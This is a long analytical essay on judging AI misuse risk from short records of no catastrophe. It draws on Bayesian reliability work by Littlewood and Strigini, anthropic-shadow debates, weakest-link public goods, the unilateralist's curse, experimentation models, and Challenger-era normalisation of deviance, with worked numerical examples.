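People can act before the evidence reaches 5% significance. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which describes how likely they think each possible event rate is, and revises it as years pass with or without events. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a convenient prior called the gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter *a*, a rate parameter *b* and a mean of *a*/*b*. After *x* events in *t* years, the mean becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*), so the prior works much like an imaginary earlier record of *a* events in *b* years.

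Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% a year, using a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 50, would lower her estimate only slightly after four clean years, to 1/54, or 1.85%. One catastrophe in those four years would nearly double her original estimate, to 2/54, or 3.7%. The small change after a clean record is reasonable, since at 2% a year she already expected four clean years.

But the 50 imaginary years outweigh the four real ones. A second person may also expect 2% but with much less confidence, using a shape of 0.1 and a rate of 5. A third may not favour any catastrophe rate over another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this kind of flat prior, which corresponds to a shape of 1 and a rate of 0.

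| Prior | Estimate before | After four clean years | After one catastrophe in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, rate 50 | 2% a year | 1.85% | 3.7% |
| Shape 0.1, rate 5 | 2% a year | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Flat | None | 25% | 50% |

After the same four years without a catastrophe, the last person's estimate is more than thirteen times the first person's. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic, since it gives a thousand catastrophes a year as much weight as one. But the first two people began with the same estimate, and after one catastrophe their estimates differ by more than a factor of three, so two ministries could disagree this much without either making an arithmetic mistake.

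Bayesian reasoning can also compare rules with less data, but one event provides little evidence. Suppose someone gives even odds that the new rule halves the rate or makes no difference. Then one catastrophe happens at a centre under the old rule. The chance that it would happen there, rather than under the new rule, was two in three if the new rule works and one in two if it does not, so her confidence in the new rule rises from 50% to 57%. Had it happened under the new rule, her confidence would have fallen to 40%. Either shift might justify a cheap precaution, but would hardly settle an existing disagreement between centres.

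### What engineers concluded about software that never fails

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about computers in aircraft and other places where a failure can kill. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They cite a calculation that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

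If software has run for t₀ hours in a test without failing, a flat prior on its failure rate gives a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) that it will run for another t hours without failing. This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a clean record gives even odds of another clean period of the same length. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an engineer would first have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

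A stronger prior does not really solve this. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and a test that lasts only a thousand hours. They look for prior beliefs that would let an engineer accept the system after a clean test. One such prior gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the clean test adds only four percentage points.

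Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system whose programmers tried to repair every fault they found. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and remove the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. AI developers who block the tricks that users try every day may likewise leave their systems vulnerable to much rarer ones.

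Centres that copy one another are relying, more or less, on the record of a method instead of a product. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and one starts with no idea how good it is, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, leaving a one in twelve chance that the eleventh centre to use the method will fail. Even this estimate assumes that the first ten centres knew they had succeeded, but a developer that has seen no attack in four years does not know whether its safeguards meet a standard of, say, one catastrophe in a thousand years.

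Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but it remained doubtful whether the simulations were realistic and could recognise failures. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be established. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and what people already know about similar systems. Their conclusion has reached at least one industry standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-7 accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

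Misuse is in one way an easier case than aircraft software. A government might be content with even odds of a century without a catastrophe. If it has had four years without one, it needs a record 25 times as long, whereas an engineer who has tested software for a thousand hours and needs a billion must test for a million times as long. But engineers can run more tests, or run many copies of a program at once, while a government that relies only on the absence of attacks has to wait for more years to pass.

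Later work has tried to make the prior less arbitrary. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, for example that she is 90% sure the failure rate is below some figure. She then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion. Under that prior, the evidence may give her claim no support. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers the complaint that such results are too pessimistic by arguing that the method can be no more conservative than the assessor's own beliefs and observations allow. A developer using this method to support a claim about misuse would at least have to say which part of its confidence came from the record and which part from its prior beliefs.

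The same paper discusses whether a centre should restart its count from zero after fixing the fault that caused a disaster. Restarting discards the failure along with the good years. The paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. In the example with shape 1 and rate 50, suppose one catastrophe happens in the first four years and none in the next four. The full record gives 2/58, or 3.4% a year, while restarting after the catastrophe gives 1.85%. Assuming that the fix changed nothing is still not the worst case, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault.

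### When a few attacks do most of the harm

The discussion so far has treated all catastrophes as equally severe, but some could be thousands of times worse than others. If losses are heavy-tailed, the largest events are rare but account for most of the total harm. Nobody knows the distribution for AI misuse, so the following numbers are invented. If 90% of attacks kill 1,000 people, 9% kill 100,000 and 1% kill 10 million, the average is about 110,000 deaths per attack, and the deadliest 1% of attacks cause 91% of the deaths.

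After ten such attacks, there would be a 90% chance that none had killed 10 million people. The recorded average would then be about 10,000 deaths per attack, one eleventh of the true average. Even after the 71 attacks needed to compare two rules, there would still be about a 50% chance that none had killed 10 million.

This also affects which rules look successful. A filter that stops amateurs might halve the number of attacks but do nothing about a well-funded group capable of the worst attack. Centres would see attacks fall clearly and copy the filter, even though the expected number of deaths hardly changed. They could count deaths instead, but a total that depends on one event in a hundred takes even longer to estimate.

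### Records that go out of date

All these calculations also assume that next year will resemble the last four. Littlewood and Strigini warn that forecasts from a failure record are a sophisticated form of extrapolation. They point out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can behave very differently at two sites. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how it would perform in another.

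Suppose that the rate of catastrophes doubles every year because models become more capable and more people learn how to misuse them. If the rate in the fourth clean year was r, the earlier years had rates of r/2, r/4 and r/8, for a total of 1.875r. By the rule of three, r could then be as high as 1.6, and the expected number of catastrophes in the coming year could be as high as 3.2. The bound was 0.75 with a constant rate. Even an endless record of clean years would only lower the new bound to 3, because the risk in the distant years was so low that surviving them is little evidence of safety now.

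The doubling is only an illustration, and the trend could run the other way. Safeguards may improve faster than attackers do, in which case the old record would make the future look more dangerous than it is. We cannot tell from a clean record which of these is happening, because it shows no catastrophes in either case.

Attackers make it harder to infer safety from years without a catastrophe than it is for aircraft software. Aircraft software fails when it happens to receive an input that triggers a fault, and engineers can try to test it on the inputs it will meet in service. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause a failure. Once someone publishes a way around a filter, the risk can rise suddenly even though the developer has changed nothing.

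Engineers try to keep old evidence relevant by changing a trusted design a little at a time and leaving each version in use until it has built up a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini think this is good practice but not a complete answer, because reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. It also takes time. A developer that replaces its model every six months gets at most six months of experience with each version, so it would need data on events that happen more often than catastrophes, perhaps precursors.

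### Events that would leave no observers

Another objection to relying on a clean record is that if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so any record people have is free of such events. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that can cause extinction. They focus mainly on natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

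In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, which humanity survives in 50. Humanity is therefore still alive in 550 histories, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and they conclude that the past gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

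Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accepted that the Earth's survival could not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare. They instead used the ages of planets and the Earth's relatively late formation to derive an upper limit of one such event per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. No comparable limit exists for the misuse of AI, because we have no other civilisations to compare ours with.

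Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 5.5 but argues that it does not show people should correct their estimates upwards. Survivors are likely to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. Once people know how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal tells them nothing more about how often eruptions happen. Over a long enough record, the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

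Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill could have looked at Earth and found it dead. When she sees that life there has survived for a great many generations, she rightly concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has essentially the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for him to conclude anything else just because he would not have existed if a fatal eruption had happened.

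*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the same idea to the Cold War. Suppose it is equally likely beforehand that such a conflict carries a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. The chance of survival is 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so survivors should lower their probability of the high-risk case from 50% to 1.1%. The post gets this answer under both of the main theories of how to reason about one's own existence, though its example assumes a single inhabited world.

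The critics seem to have the stronger argument, though the question isn't settled. It would be strange if evidence lost its force merely because nobody could have observed the alternative. But Thomas expects disagreement over one of his premises, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also finds the usual way of estimating catastrophic risk probably acceptable, but its author worries about having missed something, given how many clever people believe the opposite.

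For most misuse catastrophes, it hardly matters who is right, because the correction is small. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving it. Even Ćirković and colleagues' formula then gives a correction factor of only about 1.005, or half of one per cent. An attack that killed ten million people would leave billions alive to remember it. The correction could become large only for an attack that might leave no one alive.

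## When one centre's failure cannot be contained

In Ostrom's example of three fisheries, each authority failed one time in ten, and the whole coast collapsed only if all three failed in the same round. Having several authorities was safer because overfishing on one stretch did not harm the other two. But if one centre's failure can allow an attack that harms people everywhere, dividing the work among three centres can make everyone less safe.

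### Three locks or three doors

Even when failures stay local, as in the fisheries, dividing authority does not change the average damage but only spreads it across more, smaller failures. This helps people only if one total collapse is worse than three partial ones combined. Suppose the loss is 1 unit if one stretch of coast collapses, 2 if two do, and 10 if all three do. The expected loss is then 1.0 under a single agency and about 0.31 under three authorities.

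Now suppose that the three centres guard against an attack that harms everyone. A single centre would fail to stop the attacker 10% of the time. If he has to defeat all three, he succeeds 0.1% of the time. If he has to defeat only one, he succeeds 27.1% of the time, because all three centres hold only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time.

The table assumes that each centre fails one time in ten, independently of the others. The last column shows how low each centre's failure rate would have to be for several centres together to be as safe as one.

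| Centres | All fail (locks) | At least one fails (doors) | Rate per centre that keeps the doors at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65.1% | 1.0% |

Learning has to cut each centre's failure rate substantially just to offset the risk added by having more centres. If three centres learn enough from one another to halve their failure rates from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one fails is still 14.3%, higher than the 10% for a single centre without that learning.

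These figures assume an attacker who tries every developer. Someone who picks one at random and gives up after a refusal succeeds 10% of the time, however many developers there are. The comparison also assumes that a single agency would fail no more often than each of the three centres. If the agency is slow, or the industry has captured it, it might fail more than 27.1% of the time, and three separate centres would then be safer even though an attacker needs only one of them to fail. Merging the rule-makers into one regulator also still leaves an attacker three developers to try if each can make its own mistakes in applying the rules.

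### Failures with a shared cause

The 0.1% figure for three locks depends on the centres failing for separate reasons. Suppose that a tenth of each centre's 10% failure rate comes from a cause that makes all three fail together, such as a flaw in a filter they all bought from the same supplier. This shared cause occurs 1% of the time. When it does not occur, each centre must fail about 9.1% of the time for its own reasons to keep its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.1%, roughly ten times the independent figure. Adding more centres hardly helps, because the shared cause would make even a hundred of them all fail 1% of the time.

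| Share of failures with a common cause | All three fail (locks) | At least one fails (doors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Half | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Common causes make a catastrophe much more likely when every centre must fail to produce it, but slightly less likely when one failure is enough, because the failures bunch together in the same rounds. In Ostrom's fisheries, copying meant giving up some redundancy. When one failure is enough, the centres have no redundancy to lose, so they can all adopt the same rule, provided it fails no more often than the rules it replaces.

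Legally independent centres can still fail for the same reason, such as a shared belief. Wilson (2002), in *Scientific Uncertainty, Complex Systems, and the Design of Common-Pool Institutions*, describes how an international commission for the northwest Atlantic came to manage each fish species as if it lived in isolation. When the United States and Canada extended their fishing jurisdictions in 1977, both adopted this approach almost unchanged. It rests on the belief that a stock's future size depends strongly on how many adults are left to spawn. According to Wilson, scientists claimed to have found this relationship in only a few stocks, and only when those stocks were very small. If something else matters more, such as habitat or the survival of local spawning groups, both countries could fish moderately, as the theory recommends, and still overfish.

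The shared theory also affected which rules people tried. Fishers in New England often proposed closing spawning areas, and the federal fisheries service objected just as often that nobody could show a benefit. The service preferred rules that its standard models could easily analyse. Two AI regulators that relied on the same list of dangerous capabilities could likewise overlook the same danger, and neither would have much reason to test for it.

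### Weakest links and best shots

Economists classify joint protection in a related way, by how individual contributions combine. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute to it. In the usual theory, the group's protection is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considers two other cases, in which protection equals the smallest contribution, as with the links of a chain, or the largest, as when one success is enough for everybody.

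The two structures give people different incentives. On a low island where each family maintains the sea wall in front of its own land, the lowest stretch decides whether the island floods. A family that neglects its stretch floods itself along with everyone else, and its neighbours cannot make up for this by building higher. Each family therefore has good reason to match the others, but no reason to do more. With a best-shot good, such as a cure that anyone may use, each person is tempted to let somebody else pay for it. Hirshleifer shows that, compared with the usual theory, people underprovide by less when the weakest link decides the outcome and by more when the best shot does. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments with human subjects, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this pattern.

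Controls on misuse include examples of both structures, as well as some where contributions add up.

| Control | Structure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with pathogens, among equally capable models | Weakest link | The attacker needs only one model that answers |
| Checking orders for synthetic DNA | Weakest link | One careless seller is enough |
| Keeping model weights from thieves | Weakest link | One stolen copy is enough |
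| Inventing a better filter or a vaccine and sharing it | Best shot | Everyone can use the best one |
| Noticing an attack and raising the alarm | Best shot | One good detector can warn everybody |
| Reporting suspicious accounts to other developers | Sum | Each report adds some information |

Hirshleifer's more hopeful result for weakest links may not apply to AI developers. The island families keep up their walls because they would drown too, whereas a developer bears only a small part of the harm from an attack. Suppose a better filter costs $10 million a year and prevents $1 billion in expected harm, of which the developer would bear $5 million. The developer would lose money by buying the filter, but if it is the weakest link, everybody else is only as safe as its old filter allows. Hirshleifer uses the weakest-link structure to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters,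 when the community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. But the motive to act unselfishly is probably weaker before an attack, when nobody can see which developer's safeguards are about to fail.

Suppose an attacker needs help from an AI model, then synthetic DNA, then access to a laboratory. He has to get past all three layers, but if each layer has three centres, he needs only one lax centre in each. If each centre independently fails 10% of the time, each layer fails 27.1% of the time, and all three fail 0.271³ = 2.0% of the time. That is twenty times the risk with one centre per layer, but only a fifth of the risk with a single centre and no other layers. Blomquist and Schröder say that whether redundancy does more good than harm is an empirical question that depends on the situation and the analyst's criteria. In this example, additional centres lower the risk if they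 add a layer and raise it if they give the attacker another option within an existing layer.

### The most optimistic centre decides

Centres can also cause harm by acting on an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, which they call the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

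Suppose that five developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model, and that publishing would do 1 unit of net harm. Each independently estimates the net benefit, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. Even if none of them is greedy or careless, each has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%. With twenty developers, it is 97%.

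The variety that Ostrom valued makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If the five developers' judgements vary twice as much, the chance that at least one publishes rises to 84%. A fishing village can learn from trying an unusual idea about the closed season, but nobody can recall published weights, so the developer most in favour of publishing decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone. In the example, a majority vote among the five developers would approve the harmful release only 3% of the time, but would approve it 97% of the time if it did 1 unit of good instead. Giving each developer a veto would go too far, since it would block the good release 58% of the time.

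*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, since people who act against the majority are sometimes right. But history is weaker evidence about irreversible steps. Good initiatives may easily have made up for bad ones that people could reverse, and few past steps have been as irreversible as releasing a model that would help someone cause a pandemic.

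### Experimenting when the news is bad

In *Breakdowns*, the economists Keller and Rady (2015) model how a group learns about a risky technology from its failures. Each player chooses between a safe machine with a known running cost and a risky one that may be good or bad. A good machine is cheaper to run than the safe one, but a bad machine breaks down too often to be worth using. The risky machines are either all good or all bad, so when one breaks down, the other players learn something about their own. Keller and Rady give the example of lithium-ion batteries, which Airbus dropped from its A350 after people suspected them of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

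In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down, so everyone gives up the risky machine for good after the first breakdown. The players begin only if they think it sufficiently unlikely that the machine is bad. For N players who cooperate, the highest acceptable probability is

p* = (r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + Ns)],

where s is the yearly cost of the safe machine, h the cost of a breakdown, λ the yearly rate of breakdowns on a bad machine and r the discount rate. Take s = 1, h = 10, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.1. A lone player should then try the risky machine if the chance that it is bad is below 75%. Three cooperating players should try it below 87.5%, and ten below 95.5%. Larger groups can afford to be bolder because one member's breakdown teaches them all. Players who each look after themselves are less bold than this, since each would like the others to take the risk, but they still experiment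 in some cases where a lone player would not.

The key assumption is that a breakdown harms only the player whose machine failed. If each breakdown took 10 units from every player, the highest acceptable probability for the group would be (r + Nλ)s / [Nλ(rh + s)]. This is still 75% for one player, but it falls to 58% for three and 52.5% for ten. A larger group should then be more cautious, but its members would have less reason to be, because each member of a group of ten would bear only a tenth of the harm they caused.

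Keller and Rady also assume players can see one another's choices as well as the results. As Horner points out, people often see how well others are doing but not what they are doing. A developer that hears of no attacks carried out with a rival's model learns little unless it knows how much risk the rival was taking.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may have many harmful uses. In their model, the technology improves faster than the old one and can spread through every sector. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage in each of them grows with the technology's power. Society does not know whether a disaster will happen, but it becomes more optimistic each year without one.

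The best policy is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and speed up later. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have adopted it cannot go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Four years without a disaster lower the 20% to only 17%, and twenty years lower it to 8.4%. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the possible damage also grows faster. Firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and they may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

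Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting depends on their assumption that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Under that assumption, a society that had adopted nothing would learn of the danger without suffering any damage. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some misuses, but less plausible for those that depend on what attackers do once they have access. They also say that early adoption might instead increase the risk or help people to learn, and they leave such experiments to future work.

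The model also makes damage proportional to adoption, so if a tenth of the sectors use the technology, the rest are safe. But a pandemic would spread beyond the sector where it began, and one customer with access might be enough to start it. The first small step could then carry much of the risk, leaving less to gain from taking the later steps slowly. Caution can also slow innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended.

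Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, worry more that centres will experiment too little or in the wrong way. In their basic model, two districts want somewhat different policies. Each chooses a policy, decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve it, and then adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's. They would gain most from experimenting with policies between their ideals, because each could then more easily use the other's success. But a district acting for itself may pick a policy its neighbour dislikes, so that the neighbour cannot simply wait and copy it.

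The effect can be large. Suppose that an experiment has an even chance of success and costs 0.35 of what a success is worth, and that a district's dissatisfaction with a policy is half the squared distance from its ideal. If the two districts' ideals are 0.8 apart, the best experiments for both together are 0.4 apart, but the districts choose policies 1.0 apart, further apart than their ideals. This weakens the premise that centres copy what works, since centres may choose experiments that are hard to copy. Callander and Harstad find that a central government that later imposes one policy on both districts can improve matters, because each district then competes to have its own experiment chosen.

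However, in this model a district whose experiment fails loses only what it spent on the attempt, and its neighbour loses nothing. Justice Louis Brandeis made the same assumption in 1932 when he praised American states for trying experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". If a failure could harm both districts, each might experiment too much because it would ignore the other's losses. A prize for the winning policy could then make this worse by giving each district another reason to take the risk.

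### When people can afford to fail

Collins's *Evolutionary policy making* compares one of Ostrom's last articles with two conditions for learning by trial and error from Tim Harford's book *Adapt*. People must be willing to decide that a policy is failing, and the failure must be survivable. For a system of many centres, "survivable" should mean that the people harmed can recover, and that the centres can still change their rules before too many more failures occur.

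A contained wave of fraud meets this condition. Suppose scammers use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives, and one bank's weak checks let them take $3,000 from each of 2,000 customers. The bank can repay the $6 million. It learns of the problem within days from angry customers, and other banks can copy its new checks before they lose anything. The scammers may move to another bank, in which case the drop in fraud at the first bank overstates how much the new checks prevent, but the second bank will notice the fraud too. Collins adds that a new policy does not feel like an experiment to the people who live under it and bear its costs, and this would probably be true of a customer who never gets her money back.

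A cyber attack that spreads but can be repaired is a harder case. Suppose an attacker gets one developer's model to write a program that shuts down hospitals in many countries. The failure is not contained, and some patients may die. But technicians can restore the hospitals' systems from backups, software companies can fix the flaw the program exploited, and every developer can block the requests the attacker used.

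Learning can, in principle, make up for the added risk from the extra doors. Suppose three developers each fail 10% of the time until the first attack, and its lessons cut each failure rate to 2%. The chance of an attack in any round then falls from 27.1% to 5.9%. On average, the three suffer more attacks at first than a single agency that learns nothing and stays at 10%, but from the nineteenth round onwards they have suffered fewer in total. If the agency learned as much from its first attack as the three did from theirs, the three would never catch up. The case for many centres therefore depends on their learning considerably more than one agency would, and on the hospitals being able to withstand the attacks in the meantime.

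An engineered pandemic does not meet the condition. The disease would cross borders whatever rules each country had chosen, and most of the harm would be irreparable. Any lessons would come only after the loss that the rules were meant to prevent. Over five rounds, three centres that each fail one time in ten have a 79% chance of letting through at least one attack, compared with 41% for a single agency with the same failure rate. For the three together to be as safe as the agency, each would have to cut its failure rate to 3.5% before the first attack.

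## How organisations misread quiet periods and single disasters

Centres keep learning while no catastrophe happens, but only from the results they can see. An AI developer finds out every week how much its safeguards cost, how long they delay a release and how many customers complain about them. If its filter wrongly refuses 200 biologists in a week, some of them will write in, but if it wrongly helps one person who is planning an attack, the developer may hear nothing for years. The people who run the filter therefore get steady evidence that it is too strict and almost none that it is too lax, even when it is too lax.

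### A worse rule with a better record

Consider two kinds of centre, with costs in millions of dollars. A lax centre spends little on safeguards. A strict one spends five times as much but is much less likely to let through a catastrophe.

| | Lax centre | Strict centre |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safeguards each year | 2 | 10 |
| Annual chance of a loss of 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| True expected cost per year | 102 | 30 |
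| Chance of ten years without a loss | 90% | 98% |
| Cost per year on a clean record | 2 | 10 |

The strict rule is much better, but after ten years nine out of ten lax centres have clean records and have spent 20 rather than 100. Ten clean years are very weak evidence of low risk. Someone who began with even odds on whether a rule's risk was 1% or 0.2% should end up only 52% confident in the lower figure. Yet anyone who compares one of these lax centres with a strict one will probably conclude that the lax rule is just as safe and far cheaper.

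Copying then spreads the worse rule. Suppose a tenth of all centres are lax. Once a year the centres pair off at random, and the one with the higher costs that year adopts the other's rule. A lax centre has lower costs than a strict one in 99% of comparisons, so after five years about 96% of centres are lax on average. The average recorded cost in a year without a catastrophe has fallen from 9.2 to 2.3, while the true expected cost has risen from 37 to 99. Every centre has looked at its neighbours and copied what seemed to work, as Ostrom hoped. Comparing less often only slows the spread. If the centres met once a decade and compared ten-year totals, the lax rule would take six meetings, or sixty years, to reach 94% of centres.

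Pooling the records would help. If twenty lax and twenty strict centres added up their costs over ten years, the strict group would have the lower total about three times in four. This is an advantage of having many centres, provided somebody collects the totals. But by then the lax group would have had two catastrophes on average, and the strict group's lower total would be due to them.

In the example, the centre counts the whole loss as its own, so bad incentives do not affect its decision. Even a centre that cared about everybody's losses could adopt the lax rule in good faith.

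### Learning a risk by experience

Experiments suggest that individuals make a similar mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles for small sums. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their odds. The other half could press two on-screen buttons, one for each gamble, as often as they liked to see what each paid before making one choice that counted. Each student faced three of the six problems.

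One problem resembles the choice between a strict and a lax rule. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, although one was not statistically significant.

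Part of the reason is that the students stopped sampling too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. Rare events are less likely than common ones to have happened recently, so people who favour recent results tend to give rare events too little weight even when they have a long record.

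Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the underweighting to sampling error. A student who never saw the big loss had little reason to fear it, so he may have reasoned well from a poor sample. A ministry's ten years of records are also a poor sample when disasters are rare. The objection affects the remedy, because if people only lack information, somebody can tell them the odds.

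Nobody knows the odds of a misuse catastrophe, and even when people know the odds of a loss, experience may override them. In other experiments, people read the odds and then chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the sure loss at first, but favoured the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. A company that begins with a sober risk assessment could similarly become more willing to gamble after a few uneventful years.

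The stakes in these experiments were tiny (32 points were worth 64 cents), and "rare" meant a probability of up to 20%. Executives whose decisions could cause mass deaths may take more care, and they can hire people to do the arithmetic. Another set of experiments is therefore useful, because it included staff from an organisation whose main work is managing dangerous technology.

### Narrow escapes that look like success

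Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager much the same as the successful one, and gave significantly different ratings only to the manager whose mission failed. This hinders learning, because organisations are unlikely to ask a manager who seems to have succeeded what nearly went wrong.

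Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect people's own decisions. In one experiment, participants received data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, online supplement). People who had information about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, a developer's official risk estimate could stay at 1% for years while its managers became bolder, and an auditor who checked only the estimate would see no change.

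Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety relative to other goals such as efficiency. Leaders can therefore help their organisations recognise near misses, at least while safety remains their priority.

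### How damage became normal at NASA

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised NASA not to launch at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged this advice, and the company's managers then withdrew it.

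For years, the leading explanation for the decision to launch Challenger was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, social scientists noted that the worried engineers were outsiders and that NASA's staff, who had never experienced a death in flight, were overconfident. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the decision was the end of a process that had gone on for years.

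The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When early flights brought back damaged rings, engineers studied the damage and judged that the shuttle could fly with it. More flights came back safely with damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and engineers came to expect damage that had once been a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as a gradual process in which people redefine an anomaly as normal. Poor communication between layers of the organisation made it worse. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also lists pressure to produce and workplace culture among the causes.

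NASA's record of successful flights before the Challenger accident contained evidence of the danger. The presidential commission found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights where they had been at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. In the discussion before the launch, people had looked mainly at flights with damage, which included both warm and cold ones. The pattern became clear only when the commission included the flights without O-ring damage. A developer that studies only the requests that got past its filter could miss a pattern in the same way.

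The two explanations suggest different remedies. If groupthink caused the accident, a better-run meeting might have stopped the launch. But if Vaughan is right, the people at that meeting would still have inherited a standard that years of small, defensible decisions had loosened. Both may be partly true, since the engineers objected and their managers overruled them.

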